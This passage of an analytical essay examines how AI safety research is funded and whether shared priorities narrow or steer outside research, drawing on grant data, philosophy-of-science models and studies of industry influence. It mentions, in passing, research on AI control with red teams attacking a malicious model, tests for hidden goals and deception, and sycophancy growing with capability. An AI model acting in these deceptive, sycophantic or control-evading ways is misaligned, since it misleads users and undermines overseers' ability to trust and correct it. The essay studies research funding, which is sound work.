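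The 2026 main round suggests that this delegation is real but limited. SFF had estimated that the Freedom track would distribute $2 million to $4 million. It ended up with $31.2 million, almost half of the $63.1 million total and more than any other track. The donors apparently didn't fix the result in advance, although they could have increased the track's budget themselves after seeing the applications.

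Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises the rounds, also declined to pass on some grants that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and says the panel's opinions were not binding. One of the four named members was FAR.AI, which has received SFF money. In October, SFF withdrew a recommendation it had already announced because of the recipient's public statements. Delegating decisions to twelve people gives applicants more chances, but those who own or administer the money can still reverse a decision.

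Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to SFF in 2026 and supplied $29 million of the round. This slightly increased his share of the field's funding, and so its concentration by donor. But SFF's recommenders and organisers, rather than Coefficient Giving's staff, decided where the money went. For a researcher whom Coefficient Giving had turned down, this was probably more useful than adding the same amount to Coefficient Giving's own budget.

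### Regranting and Lightcone Commons

Regranting relies on individual judgement even more than the S-process does, because no algorithm or committee combines the judgements. A donor or platform gives a budget to someone who knows the field, and that person, the regrantor, decides which grants to make. Manifund has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023. It publishes the grants with the reasons for them, and can pay within days.

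Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, an average of about $15,000 each. Grants this small can still have a large effect if larger funders follow them. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. This is a hand-picked success, and Timaeus might have found its first money elsewhere. It also shows that an idea first backed by independent judges may still need the largest funder's approval to grow.

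Lightcone Commons, which the LessWrong administrator Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, aims to run something like the S-process faster and for more donors. Its first donors include Tallinn, Moskovitz, two smaller funds and two other individuals. Manifund expects the first round to distribute about $45 million, more than SFF gave in 2025, and Lightcone Commons hopes to hold a round every month. It charges 5% on top of the grants, of which 2% pays the evaluators. A new donor with as little as $50,000 to give can use the same panel as Tallinn, without hiring staff or relying on Coefficient Giving's advice.

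It also gives budgets to invited "direct grantors", who can fund a project immediately, without anyone's approval. If the next round awards the project money, the first part of the award repays the direct grantor's budget. Direct grantors can therefore keep giving as long as the evaluators like their choices, but those with unusual taste run out of money. This is a sensible way to reward good predictions, but it may encourage direct grantors to guess what the evaluators want, which would reduce the independence that makes regranting attractive.

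The fifteen evaluators may be less varied than their number suggests. Several are well-known writers on LessWrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander. They often argue with one another in public, so they are unlikely to vote as a bloc. But fifteen people who read the same forum are probably less independent than fifteen people from, say, different university departments.

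Some people have also worked with more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, both evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. The former head of that programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Julian Hazell moved from Coefficient Giving to lead AI strategy at Astralis. This is unsurprising in a small field with few experienced grantmakers, and people who change employers may do so because they disagreed with the old one. Still, it means counting funders overstates the number of independent judges.

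Nobody seems to have measured how often these funders would reach the same decision. This could be measured because Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and from grantmaking.ai, a new scheme that gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in the summer of 2026. Comparing decisions on the shared applications would show whether Lightcone Commons' judges fund many proposals that the first judges turned down. If they mostly make the same choices, they add money and speed but little variety of judgement.

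### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field relies on it too heavily. Its 2025 appeal for new donors gives four reasons.

Some good projects fall outside what Good Ventures is willing to support, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Others need a mix of funders to be credible. A group working on European policy, for instance, benefits from having European funders. Many of Good Ventures' top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Where a grantee insists on this, each dollar from another funder can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more, so a small funder may have more influence than its budget suggests.

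The third reason is the most relevant to research agendas. Coefficient Giving writes that other funders "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants in the meantime. This is unusually direct evidence that a second funder's judgement can matter, since the largest funder is describing its own mistake. It also suggests that for some time the field's technical research was smaller than Coefficient Giving now thinks it should have been, because its judgement was wrong or late.

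Finally, Coefficient Giving argues that the field as a whole has too little money. It puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 falls within that range even though giving had grown by then, so either Coefficient Giving used a broader definition or Manifund's total leaves out a good deal.

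For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It also used the appeal to promote its own advice, inviting anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, though it recommended Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund too. Donors who accept would solve the first, second and fourth problems. They would help with blind spots only if they sometimes rejected the advice or took some from elsewhere.

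Far more money may soon be available. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI are both publicly traded. Anthropic has since gone public. Grantmakers are scarce, and several funders told 80,000 Hours that they worry about finding enough. New donors who want experienced advice will therefore find much of it at the organisations that already dominate, so judgement could stay concentrated even if the money comes from more donors. Donors can avoid this by hiring their own staff. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, did so in September 2026, committing €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which has a staff of four and takes applications from anyone.

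## Whether shared priorities make outside research more alike

Concentrated funding does not by itself make research uniform, since a single funder could deliberately support twenty rival agendas. Critics who accuse developers and funders of homogenisation need a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside researchers choose their topics partly from recommendation lists and grant calls.
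2. The lists and calls resemble one another.
3. Researchers therefore pursue a narrower range of agendas than they otherwise would.
4. This is a loss, because nobody yet knows which agenda will work.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still welcome the result if funders have picked the right topics. Much depends on the last step, which philosophers of science have studied for decades.

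### Why a field might want rival agendas

In a 1990 model, the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered how scientists divide themselves between rival methods for solving the same problem. Each extra person improves a method's chance of success, but by less as the method gets crowded. If everyone joins the method that looks best, the last few add almost nothing, although they could have made a real difference to the other one. Scientists who are seeking credit divide themselves more evenly, because they would have to share the credit for the popular method with many colleagues, so some try the less promising one. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* describes the lesson as a shift towards exploration, in which a selfish motive can produce better results for the whole community.

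A grant call could weaken this effect. If a funder funds the twentieth team on a listed topic as readily as the first, each team loses less by working on a crowded topic, and fewer teams have a reason to look for another.

Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, modelled what happens when scientists learn from one another. Each simulated scientist tries whichever option currently looks best, then sees their own results and those of some colleagues. An unlucky run of early results can persuade everyone to drop the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. An influential but flawed study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they focused on acid as the cause until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory in the 1980s.

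In Zollman's simulations, communities whose members saw fewer of one another's results took longer to agree but were more often right. Zollman called this useful, temporary disagreement "transient diversity". He wrote in a 2010 paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that it should last long enough that "individuals do not discard theories too quickly", but not so long that it prevents agreement. Either limiting the information scientists receive or giving them extreme opinions at the start could help, but doing both made the disagreement last too long and produced worse results than doing either alone.

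Later modellers found that the advantage of limited communication depends heavily on the model's settings. The broader finding, that groups do better if they test several options for a while, has held up well. But the delay this causes may do more harm in AI safety than in many other fields. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a community that is slow but usually right could reach the right answer too late to prevent harm.

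Avin added a funder to this kind of model. Possible projects are points on a landscape, with height representing the value of a project's results and similar projects lying close together. When a research group's grant runs out, it looks for the best project near its last one and competes with newcomers for funding. The funder can choose projects by lottery or, to represent peer review, by estimating each project's value from the known results of similar ones. On large landscapes, funding that included a lottery did significantly better, because estimates based on past results favoured cautious projects and left much of the landscape unexplored.

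Open Philanthropy's preference for areas its evaluators already knew resembles choosing by estimate. But all of Avin's simulated scientists are equally skilled, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons to have evaluators, which is to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

### When spreading people out pays

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. If all of them work on the most promising agenda, it has a 30% chance of success. If 20 work on each of five agendas, each agenda has a 15% chance, because the first few people in an area tend to make the easiest discoveries. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

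1 − (1 − 0.15)⁵ ≈ 0.56,

or 56%, which is much better than 30%.

Now suppose that 20 people are too few to build the tools an agenda needs, so each of the five agendas has only a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%, and the field would have done better to concentrate. Spreading out helps only if each agenda, with a fifth of the people, keeps a chance above about 7%, which is slightly more than a fifth of 30%.

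The 56% also depends on the agendas being independent, and agendas with different names may still share an assumption. All five might assume, for example, that lessons from today's language models will carry over to much more capable systems. Say this assumption has a 50% chance of being right, and each agenda has a 30% chance of working if the assumption is right and none if it is wrong. Each agenda still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to 42%.

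The calculation assumes that one success is enough. If safety requires several methods to work together, such as good monitoring and a reliable way to test a model's goals, the field needs people working on all of them. A shared list of priorities could then help by showing which methods are understaffed.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so people who disagree about homogenisation may actually disagree about how large a research group must be to make progress. An agenda that mostly needs one good mathematician can be sustained with little money, while one that depends on large experiments may be unable to make progress with a fifth of the staff.

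### Whether researchers follow the lists

Organisations that publish priorities often say they want other people to adopt them. UK AISI says it shares its research agenda partly to "galvanise other research bodies around this work". It also revised the priority areas for one of its grant programmes to match that agenda more closely. Open Philanthropy described the guide to its 2025 call as an "opinionated overview" that might be useful to technical people "getting started in alignment research". The guide has links to hundreds of papers and about a hundred example projects, so someone who never applied for a grant could still use it as a syllabus.

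The guide was also specific about how to do the work. Anyone proposing a test of AI control needed realistic tasks that gave a malicious model a chance to do harm, a "blue team" to build the safeguards, and a "red team" to design the attacks. Open Philanthropy also wanted alternatives to adversarial training, which meant training a model on inputs that made it misbehave. In that area it accepted only methods that made a single model behave better, and it sent proposals for surrounding a model with monitors to a different area. Two teams that followed these instructions would probably design similar experiments, though this might also make their results easier to compare.

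Open Philanthropy had earlier been less prescriptive with its AI fellowship. It listed topics only as examples, expected applications on other topics, and said it wanted researchers to "think through for themselves" what would be most valuable.

None of this shows how many people changed topic. If newcomers respond most, as the comparison with Myers's medical scientists suggested, the effect could be considerable, because AI safety is growing fast and has many newcomers.

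### How alike the lists are

The table compares Anthropic's 2025 list and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call with two other prominent sources: the 11 headings in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, and Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the agenda for a call that offered grants of up to $5 million. "Yes" means that a topic has its own heading or a named question.

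| Topic | Anthropic | Open Philanthropy | UK AISI | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What happens inside a model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Better tests of models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Theory of what models learn and why | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scalable oversight | yes | no | no | yes |
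| Risks from groups of AI agents | yes | no | no | yes |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | yes | yes | no | no |
| Defences that adapt to an attacker | yes | no | no | no |
| Model designs that are easier to understand | no | yes | no | no |
| Computational complexity, cryptography | no | no | yes | no |
| Preserving human agency | no | no | no | yes |

All four organisations name control, the inner workings of models, and testing. A researcher in any of these areas could apply almost anywhere without changing subject. The table understates the overlap because some shared topics appear under different headings. Open Philanthropy has no heading for scalable oversight, but it asks for control tests of oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In the summary of *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for mathematical guarantees, and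 proofs of what is impossible, for the same family of methods.

The documents also draw on some of the same work. Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences all cite the 2023 paper on AI control by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research. UK AISI refers applicants who want more ideas to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences also help pay for the Alignment Project. The similarity of the four organisations' priorities is therefore weaker evidence that those priorities are right than it would be if the organisations had worked independently.

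The differences are still substantial. UK AISI arranged its agenda by academic discipline so that a complexity theorist, an economist or a cognitive scientist could find a suitable problem without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, for instance, it asks for research on incentives that would lead AI agents to behave well even when they act strategically. Schmidt Sciences gives unusual attention to construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. It also asks for ways to help people act for themselves instead of having AI act for them.

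Research on the same topic can serve different agendas. One researcher may study a model's internals to detect bad behaviour with little compute, while another may hope to understand the whole network, and they would disagree about what counts as progress. The comparison also cannot reveal an agenda that all four organisations leave out.

The second premise is about half right. The four lists share a set of core problems, which matter more than the rest to anyone who wants several possible sources of funding. But together the lists cover a wider range of problems than any one of them does.

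### Grants and papers by topic

In late 2024, an analyst sorted that year's technical safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do, received 68% of the $28 million total. Funding for all other topics had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers replied that this was mostly accurate, and that many of the year's grants had come from a call for proposals on evaluations. The reply is some of the clearest evidence that a grant call can reshape a funder's portfolio. But the grantmaker objected that the database did not yet include all of the year's grants, so the total was not comparable with earlier years. The grantmaker also disagreed that few of the grants aimed directly at making AI safe, arguing that test results can persuade people to pay for safeguards they would otherwise skip.

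Coefficient Giving later put its technical safety giving for 2024 at $46 million, $18 million more than the analyst found. If the two figures cover the same programme and none of the extra $18 million went to evaluations, evaluations received 41% of the total, and funding for everything else fell by about 40%. If all of it went to evaluations, their share was about 80%. The portfolio clearly leaned towards evaluations, but the 68% figure is too uncertain to show by how much.

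It is also unclear whether the call drew people away from other safety agendas. Princeton University received $1,045,620 to build a software engineering benchmark, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 to build one that tests how well models do office work on the web. The professors who led these projects were already developing AI agents and probably had no other safety agenda to abandon. If most recipients were like them, the call added people to the field and took few from other agendas.

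Open Philanthropy also changed its emphasis. Its 2025 call for proposals covered 21 areas and left capability tests to a separate call. A funder that favours one topic for a year and then broadens its interests threatens the variety of research less than one that never changes its focus, although a group that runs out of money during that year may close before it can benefit.

Other funders' spending shows a similar pattern. In the dataset of itemised grants discussed in the previous section, evaluations received no money before 2024 and then $96.7 million, nearly all of it in two years. Canada, Australia and the European Union account for about $66 million of this. Much of the money is the budget of new government institutes that also do other work, so the "evaluations" label makes the spending of these independent funders look more concentrated on one topic than it is.

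The same dataset includes yearly paper counts based on keyword searches. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, often looks like the field's most fashionable topic.

| Papers per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

Interpretability papers increased about 9.5 times, while safety papers as a whole increased nearly 11 times. The two counts come from separate searches, so the interpretability papers are not strictly a subset of the safety papers. Still, the counts do not show interpretability coming to dominate the field during these years.

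Only about $1 million of the itemised grants went specifically to interpretability, but this understates the funding behind its growth. The figure leaves out general support for organisations that do interpretability among other things, as well as fellowships that train people to do it. It also leaves out developers' spending on their own teams, whose tools and papers outside researchers use. Google DeepMind, for example, released a large free set of interpretability tools called Gemma Scope in 2024. Private investors have put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the dataset counts that money separately because investors expect a return.

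Even so, the timing suggests that funding often arrives after a topic has attracted attention. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues published influential interpretability work in 2020, and the number of papers doubled the next year with hardly any grants for the topic. Specialist groups were testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022 and 2023, before the large grants for evaluations arrived. AI control is a partial exception. Redwood Research received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, two years before it set out its control agenda, but the money supported the organisation before it had settled on the idea.

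If funding usually follows researchers' interest in a topic, funders don't start the field's trends. They could still strengthen them by paying for topics that are already popular, leaving unpopular ones with neither attention nor money. Critics who look only at grants would also miss where the trends start. Part of the early attention to interpretability came from people at AI developers, whose papers may influence outside researchers more than any recommendation list does.

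Minority agendas do survive, but very few people work on them. Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical safety research, lists seven papers for an agenda that prepares for AI running on unfamiliar kinds of hardware. It lists four for "asymptotic guarantees", which aims to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. In terms of the earlier example, it is hard to tell whether a group this small has a 15% chance of success or a 5% one.

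### The end of FTX's grants

The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange financed, began making grants in February 2022. Within about six months it had given at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, to AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants ended, and some recipients had to return money. Because the collapse had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, it is a useful natural experiment for studying the effects of funding.

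Outside research does not appear to depend heavily on any one large funder, because output grew when such dependence should have reduced it. The number of safety papers more than doubled in 2023 and more than doubled again in 2024. New groups also continued to appear, including Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Both began in 2023.

In 2022 Redwood received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX. In 2023 its itemised grants fell about 70%, to $5.3 million, and that same year it set out the control agenda that now appears on all four of the lists compared above. The drop in new funding evidently did not stop Redwood from producing an original idea, though the earlier grants may still have been paying salaries.

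This supports only tentative conclusions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and the surge of interest could easily have hidden any damage from the collapse. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also increased its grants from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, a rise larger than FTX's total recorded giving to AI safety. Papers also often appear a year or more after they are funded.

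The total number of papers also doesn't measure their variety. A better test would compare topics that FTX had funded heavily with topics it had ignored, and check whether the first group shrank relative to the second after 2022. It could also follow individual recipients to see whether, when they applied to other funders, they kept their agendas or adopted the new funder's preferences. Without such a comparison, the episode suggests that the field can survive the loss of a large donor, but it doesn't show whether the research that continued became more alike.

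### New organisations and requests for alternatives

The strongest evidence that outside research is not becoming more alike is the number of new organisations. The dataset records 24 founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many are small specialists, including Palisade Research and Gray Swan in AI security, Geodesic in monitoring models' written reasoning, and Softmax in how groups of AI agents can cooperate. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

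The record is partly due to the dataset covering recent years in more detail. More organisations also do not always mean more research agendas. At least six of the 2024 group work on interpretability, so they added competition within a popular area. Some of these groups may disagree deeply about method, in which case the field gained variety that a count by topic would miss.

Research on the older subjects of foundations and strategy also lost nearly all of its share of recorded events without becoming less active. It made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013, but only 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. The earlier period has nine events, so 67% is six of them. The later period has at least 82, so 6% is about five, in a much shorter time.

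Developers and funders have also asked for alternatives to the most popular methods. Open Philanthropy wanted research on model internals that went "beyond sparse autoencoders", then the most widely studied technique for breaking a model's activity into understandable parts. It also marked alternatives to adversarial training as one of its favourite areas. Anthropic pointed readers to its interpretability team's work but said there was "ample space for other approaches" to understanding what models are thinking.

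Open Philanthropy was more cautious about entirely new agendas. It set a high bar for three areas: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning systems far beyond human ability. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid these. Yet in the same call it acknowledged an "important and salient possibility" that no current approach would be enough for such systems. A high bar is understandable, since evaluators have little evidence for judging a new idea, and most new ideas fail. But if the reason to want variety is that every existing agenda may be wrong, proposals for new agendas matter most, and a funder that encourages new methods mainly within familiar areas provides only part of the benefit.

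The Alignment Project went further. UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", and in *Our priority research areas* it also welcomes projects on problems it does not list. Its grants suggest that it followed through. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

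The institute's staff influenced the proposals by helping the 101 shortlisted applicants refine their plans and their explanations of how the research would make AI safer. But economists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety probably would not have done this research without the programme, and they brought methods that few AI safety researchers use.

The institute had expected to reopen applications for the programme in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Grants from the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Unless they find other support when the money runs out, some recipients will have to return to their old subjects or rewrite their plans for funders with more conventional priorities.

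## Whether outside research is steered toward what developers can use

Outside research could cover many topics and still mostly serve the companies that build the models. Critics who allege this kind of channelling are making two complaints. The first is that taxpayers and charities pay for work that improves developers' products or reputations, and that developers could have paid for themselves. The second is that nobody does the work that might slow developers down or embarrass them.

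Either complaint could be true without the other. Public grants might fund one university team to make chatbots more helpful and another to document the harm chatbots do. Critics also need to show that developers caused the pattern, because researchers may have their own reasons for choosing a topic that suits a developer.

### How a company can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Saying that company money steers research doesn't have to be an attack on researchers' honesty, though those who take the money often hear it that way. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how, when honest researchers disagree about methods, a company can fund the ones whose methods already give results it likes.

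Their main case is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed that such drugs might prevent heart attacks, warned that they could also make an irregular heartbeat worse. Lown's group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

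Drug companies funded the quicker studies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. Morganroth kept his views and became one of the field's most influential figures. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

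Someone might still suspect that the money had unconsciously changed the researchers' judgement. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it could not. They adapted Zollman's model from the previous section, and their version runs as follows:

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 45%, but nobody knows this. As in Zollman's version, they try whichever looks better and learn from one another's results.
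2. Researchers measure success in slightly different ways, so some methods make B look better than it is.
3. Researchers also differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round.
4. Now and then someone leaves and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy someone with a high output.
5. A company that sells B funds every researcher whose method makes B look more than, say, three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for extra trials.

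The company funds researcher *i* if *p*ᵢ(B) > *p*(B) + *T*, where *p*ᵢ(B) is B's success rate under that researcher's method, *p*(B) is the true rate and *T* is the company's threshold. The money only pays for more trials, which bring the funded researchers more students and more influence over their colleagues. It does not directly change anyone's beliefs.

Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the chance further. If researchers all agreed on methods, the company would have nobody to favour. This complicates the previous section's case for variety, because a more varied field also gives a company more to choose from.

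Holman and Bruner then added an independent public funder. It made matters worse when it rewarded the most productive researchers, because company money had helped many of them become productive, but it helped when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

One weakness of the model is its assumption that the company knows from the start how biased each method is. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) removed that assumption in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*. In their version, the company started without this knowledge and learned whom to fund from the results it got. With 100 scientists and 400 rounds of funding, it could still pull the community away from the truth. Adding a funder that chose projects at random weakened the effect considerably. They also doubt that a public funder could reliably ignore company-funded work, since researchers often disclose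 such funding poorly.

### What selection would look like in AI safety

Both models concern a single factual question that the company wants answered a particular way. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably whether an AI model is safe to release. Suppose ten honest teams each run 60 tests a year for hidden goals in an AI model. Five teams use a quick method that finds a problem in 5% of tests, and five use a slower search that finds one in 15%. Together they find problems in 10% of tests.

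The developer then gives the quick teams free compute, and they triple their output. The overall rate falls to 7.5%, although no team has changed its method and the model is no safer. If newcomers learn from whoever publishes most, three-quarters of the next generation will use the quick method. If the developer gives quick teams the same support, the overall rate then falls to 6%.

Readers who notice that the methods differ can correct for it, which the simulated scientists cannot do. But the cardiologists also knew they disagreed about methods, and the quick method still became standard.

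The charge of channelling is mostly about research topics. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) notes that industrial selection can also work through the questions that scientists choose for their own reasons. A related tactic is to fund sound research on other causes of a problem. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), technology companies have moved research away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. In AI safety, this would mean much research on criminals who misuse chatbots and little on chatbots that harm ordinary customers.

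Developers have so far given outside technical researchers far less money than philanthropists and governments have. Their main means of selection are free compute and early access to models. Philanthropists could still amplify a developer's choices without meaning to, as the public funder did in the simulation, by rewarding teams for papers that free compute helped them write. (Some funders also have financial ties to developers, which a later section covers.)

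### What developers publish and what they leave out

The subsidy complaint depends partly on what safety research developers already do themselves. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted the 80 papers they found by topic and asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful.

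| Topic | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected developers to do |
|---|---:|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | continue |
| Interpretability | 19 | continue |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | continue |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | continue |
| Power-seeking | 3 | increase somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | increase somewhat |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | increase somewhat |
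| Control of untrusted models | 0 | increase somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | neglect |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | neglect |
| Safety among many AI agents | 0 | neglect |

The counts leave out unpublished work and, because the search was narrow, some published papers, including work by DeepMind on cooperation between agents. The field was also much smaller then than it is now. But the counts can be used to check whether Anthropic, in its January 2025 recommendations, asked outside researchers for work that developers were neglecting.

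Anthropic asked for work on control, on groups of agents and on removing dangerous knowledge. Together these topics accounted for two of the 80 papers, which supports the view that its list was partly a list of gaps. But Anthropic also asked for work on interpretability and on supervising models, topics on which the three companies had already published heavily.

Anthropic had no heading for safety by design, which aims to replace today's way of building AI with something easier to prove safe. A critic would point out that, of the neglected topics, this one most threatens developers' current products. But Anthropic may have thought it unpromising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent nonprofit that did much of the early work on one branch of it, had lost confidence that the work would succeed in time. ARIA, the British research agency, put £59 million into another branch,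 so the topic did receive funding.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared developers' papers with those of outside researchers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Microsoft and Meta as well as the three above) and six American universities. A language model identified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people are using AI products.

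Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of these risks. Strauss and colleagues emphasise how low the company figure is, but the small difference between the two is just as relevant to whether outside research is steered toward what developers can use. If commercial motives were the main reason for the neglect, university papers should have mentioned these risks much more often than company papers did.

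The differences between topics are larger than the totals show, and they are easier to see as rates. The rates below come from their counts, which credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors.

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |
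| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |

Companies wrote about errors at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. This fits a commercial explanation, since customers pay for accurate answers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But companies and universities wrote about flattery, persuasion and addiction at about the same rates, even though these topics could be very embarrassing to a developer. All of these numbers are rough, because the company counts are often below ten and a keyword search would miss a paper on emotional dependence that used none of the chosen words.

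### Whether company money buys influence

In the industrial selection model, a company's money matters because it makes the researchers it favours more influential. There is some evidence of this in AI research as a whole. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. It counts only funding acknowledged in the papers, so its figures are a minimum for how much research industry pays for.

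The share of papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

It is hard to say how much of the difference in citations the money caused. Companies may choose teams that would have done well anyway, and papers on commercially important topics may attract more readers. The data also cover AI in general and stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so they are weak evidence about safety research today.

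Access to models may matter more than money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language research. Of these, 87 used a model that somebody else had already trained, and companies had made nearly all such models. Researchers who depend on a company's models will tend to choose questions they can study with those models, whoever pays their salaries. Aitken and colleagues say that their findings don't prove corporate capture, which is very hard to establish without evidence of intent or of what researchers would otherwise have done.

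### When a safety score mostly measures ability

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary product improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. It used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single scale that best explained the differences between 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation, and the paper treated each model's position on it as that model's general ability.

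They then ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts | 89% |
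| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

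For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Several supposed safety tests were therefore at least as closely tied to general ability as ordinary ability tests are. A charity that pays researchers to raise scores on these tests may be funding improvements that developers would have made anyway by training larger models. The case for outside funding is stronger for work on sycophancy, which got worse as models improved.

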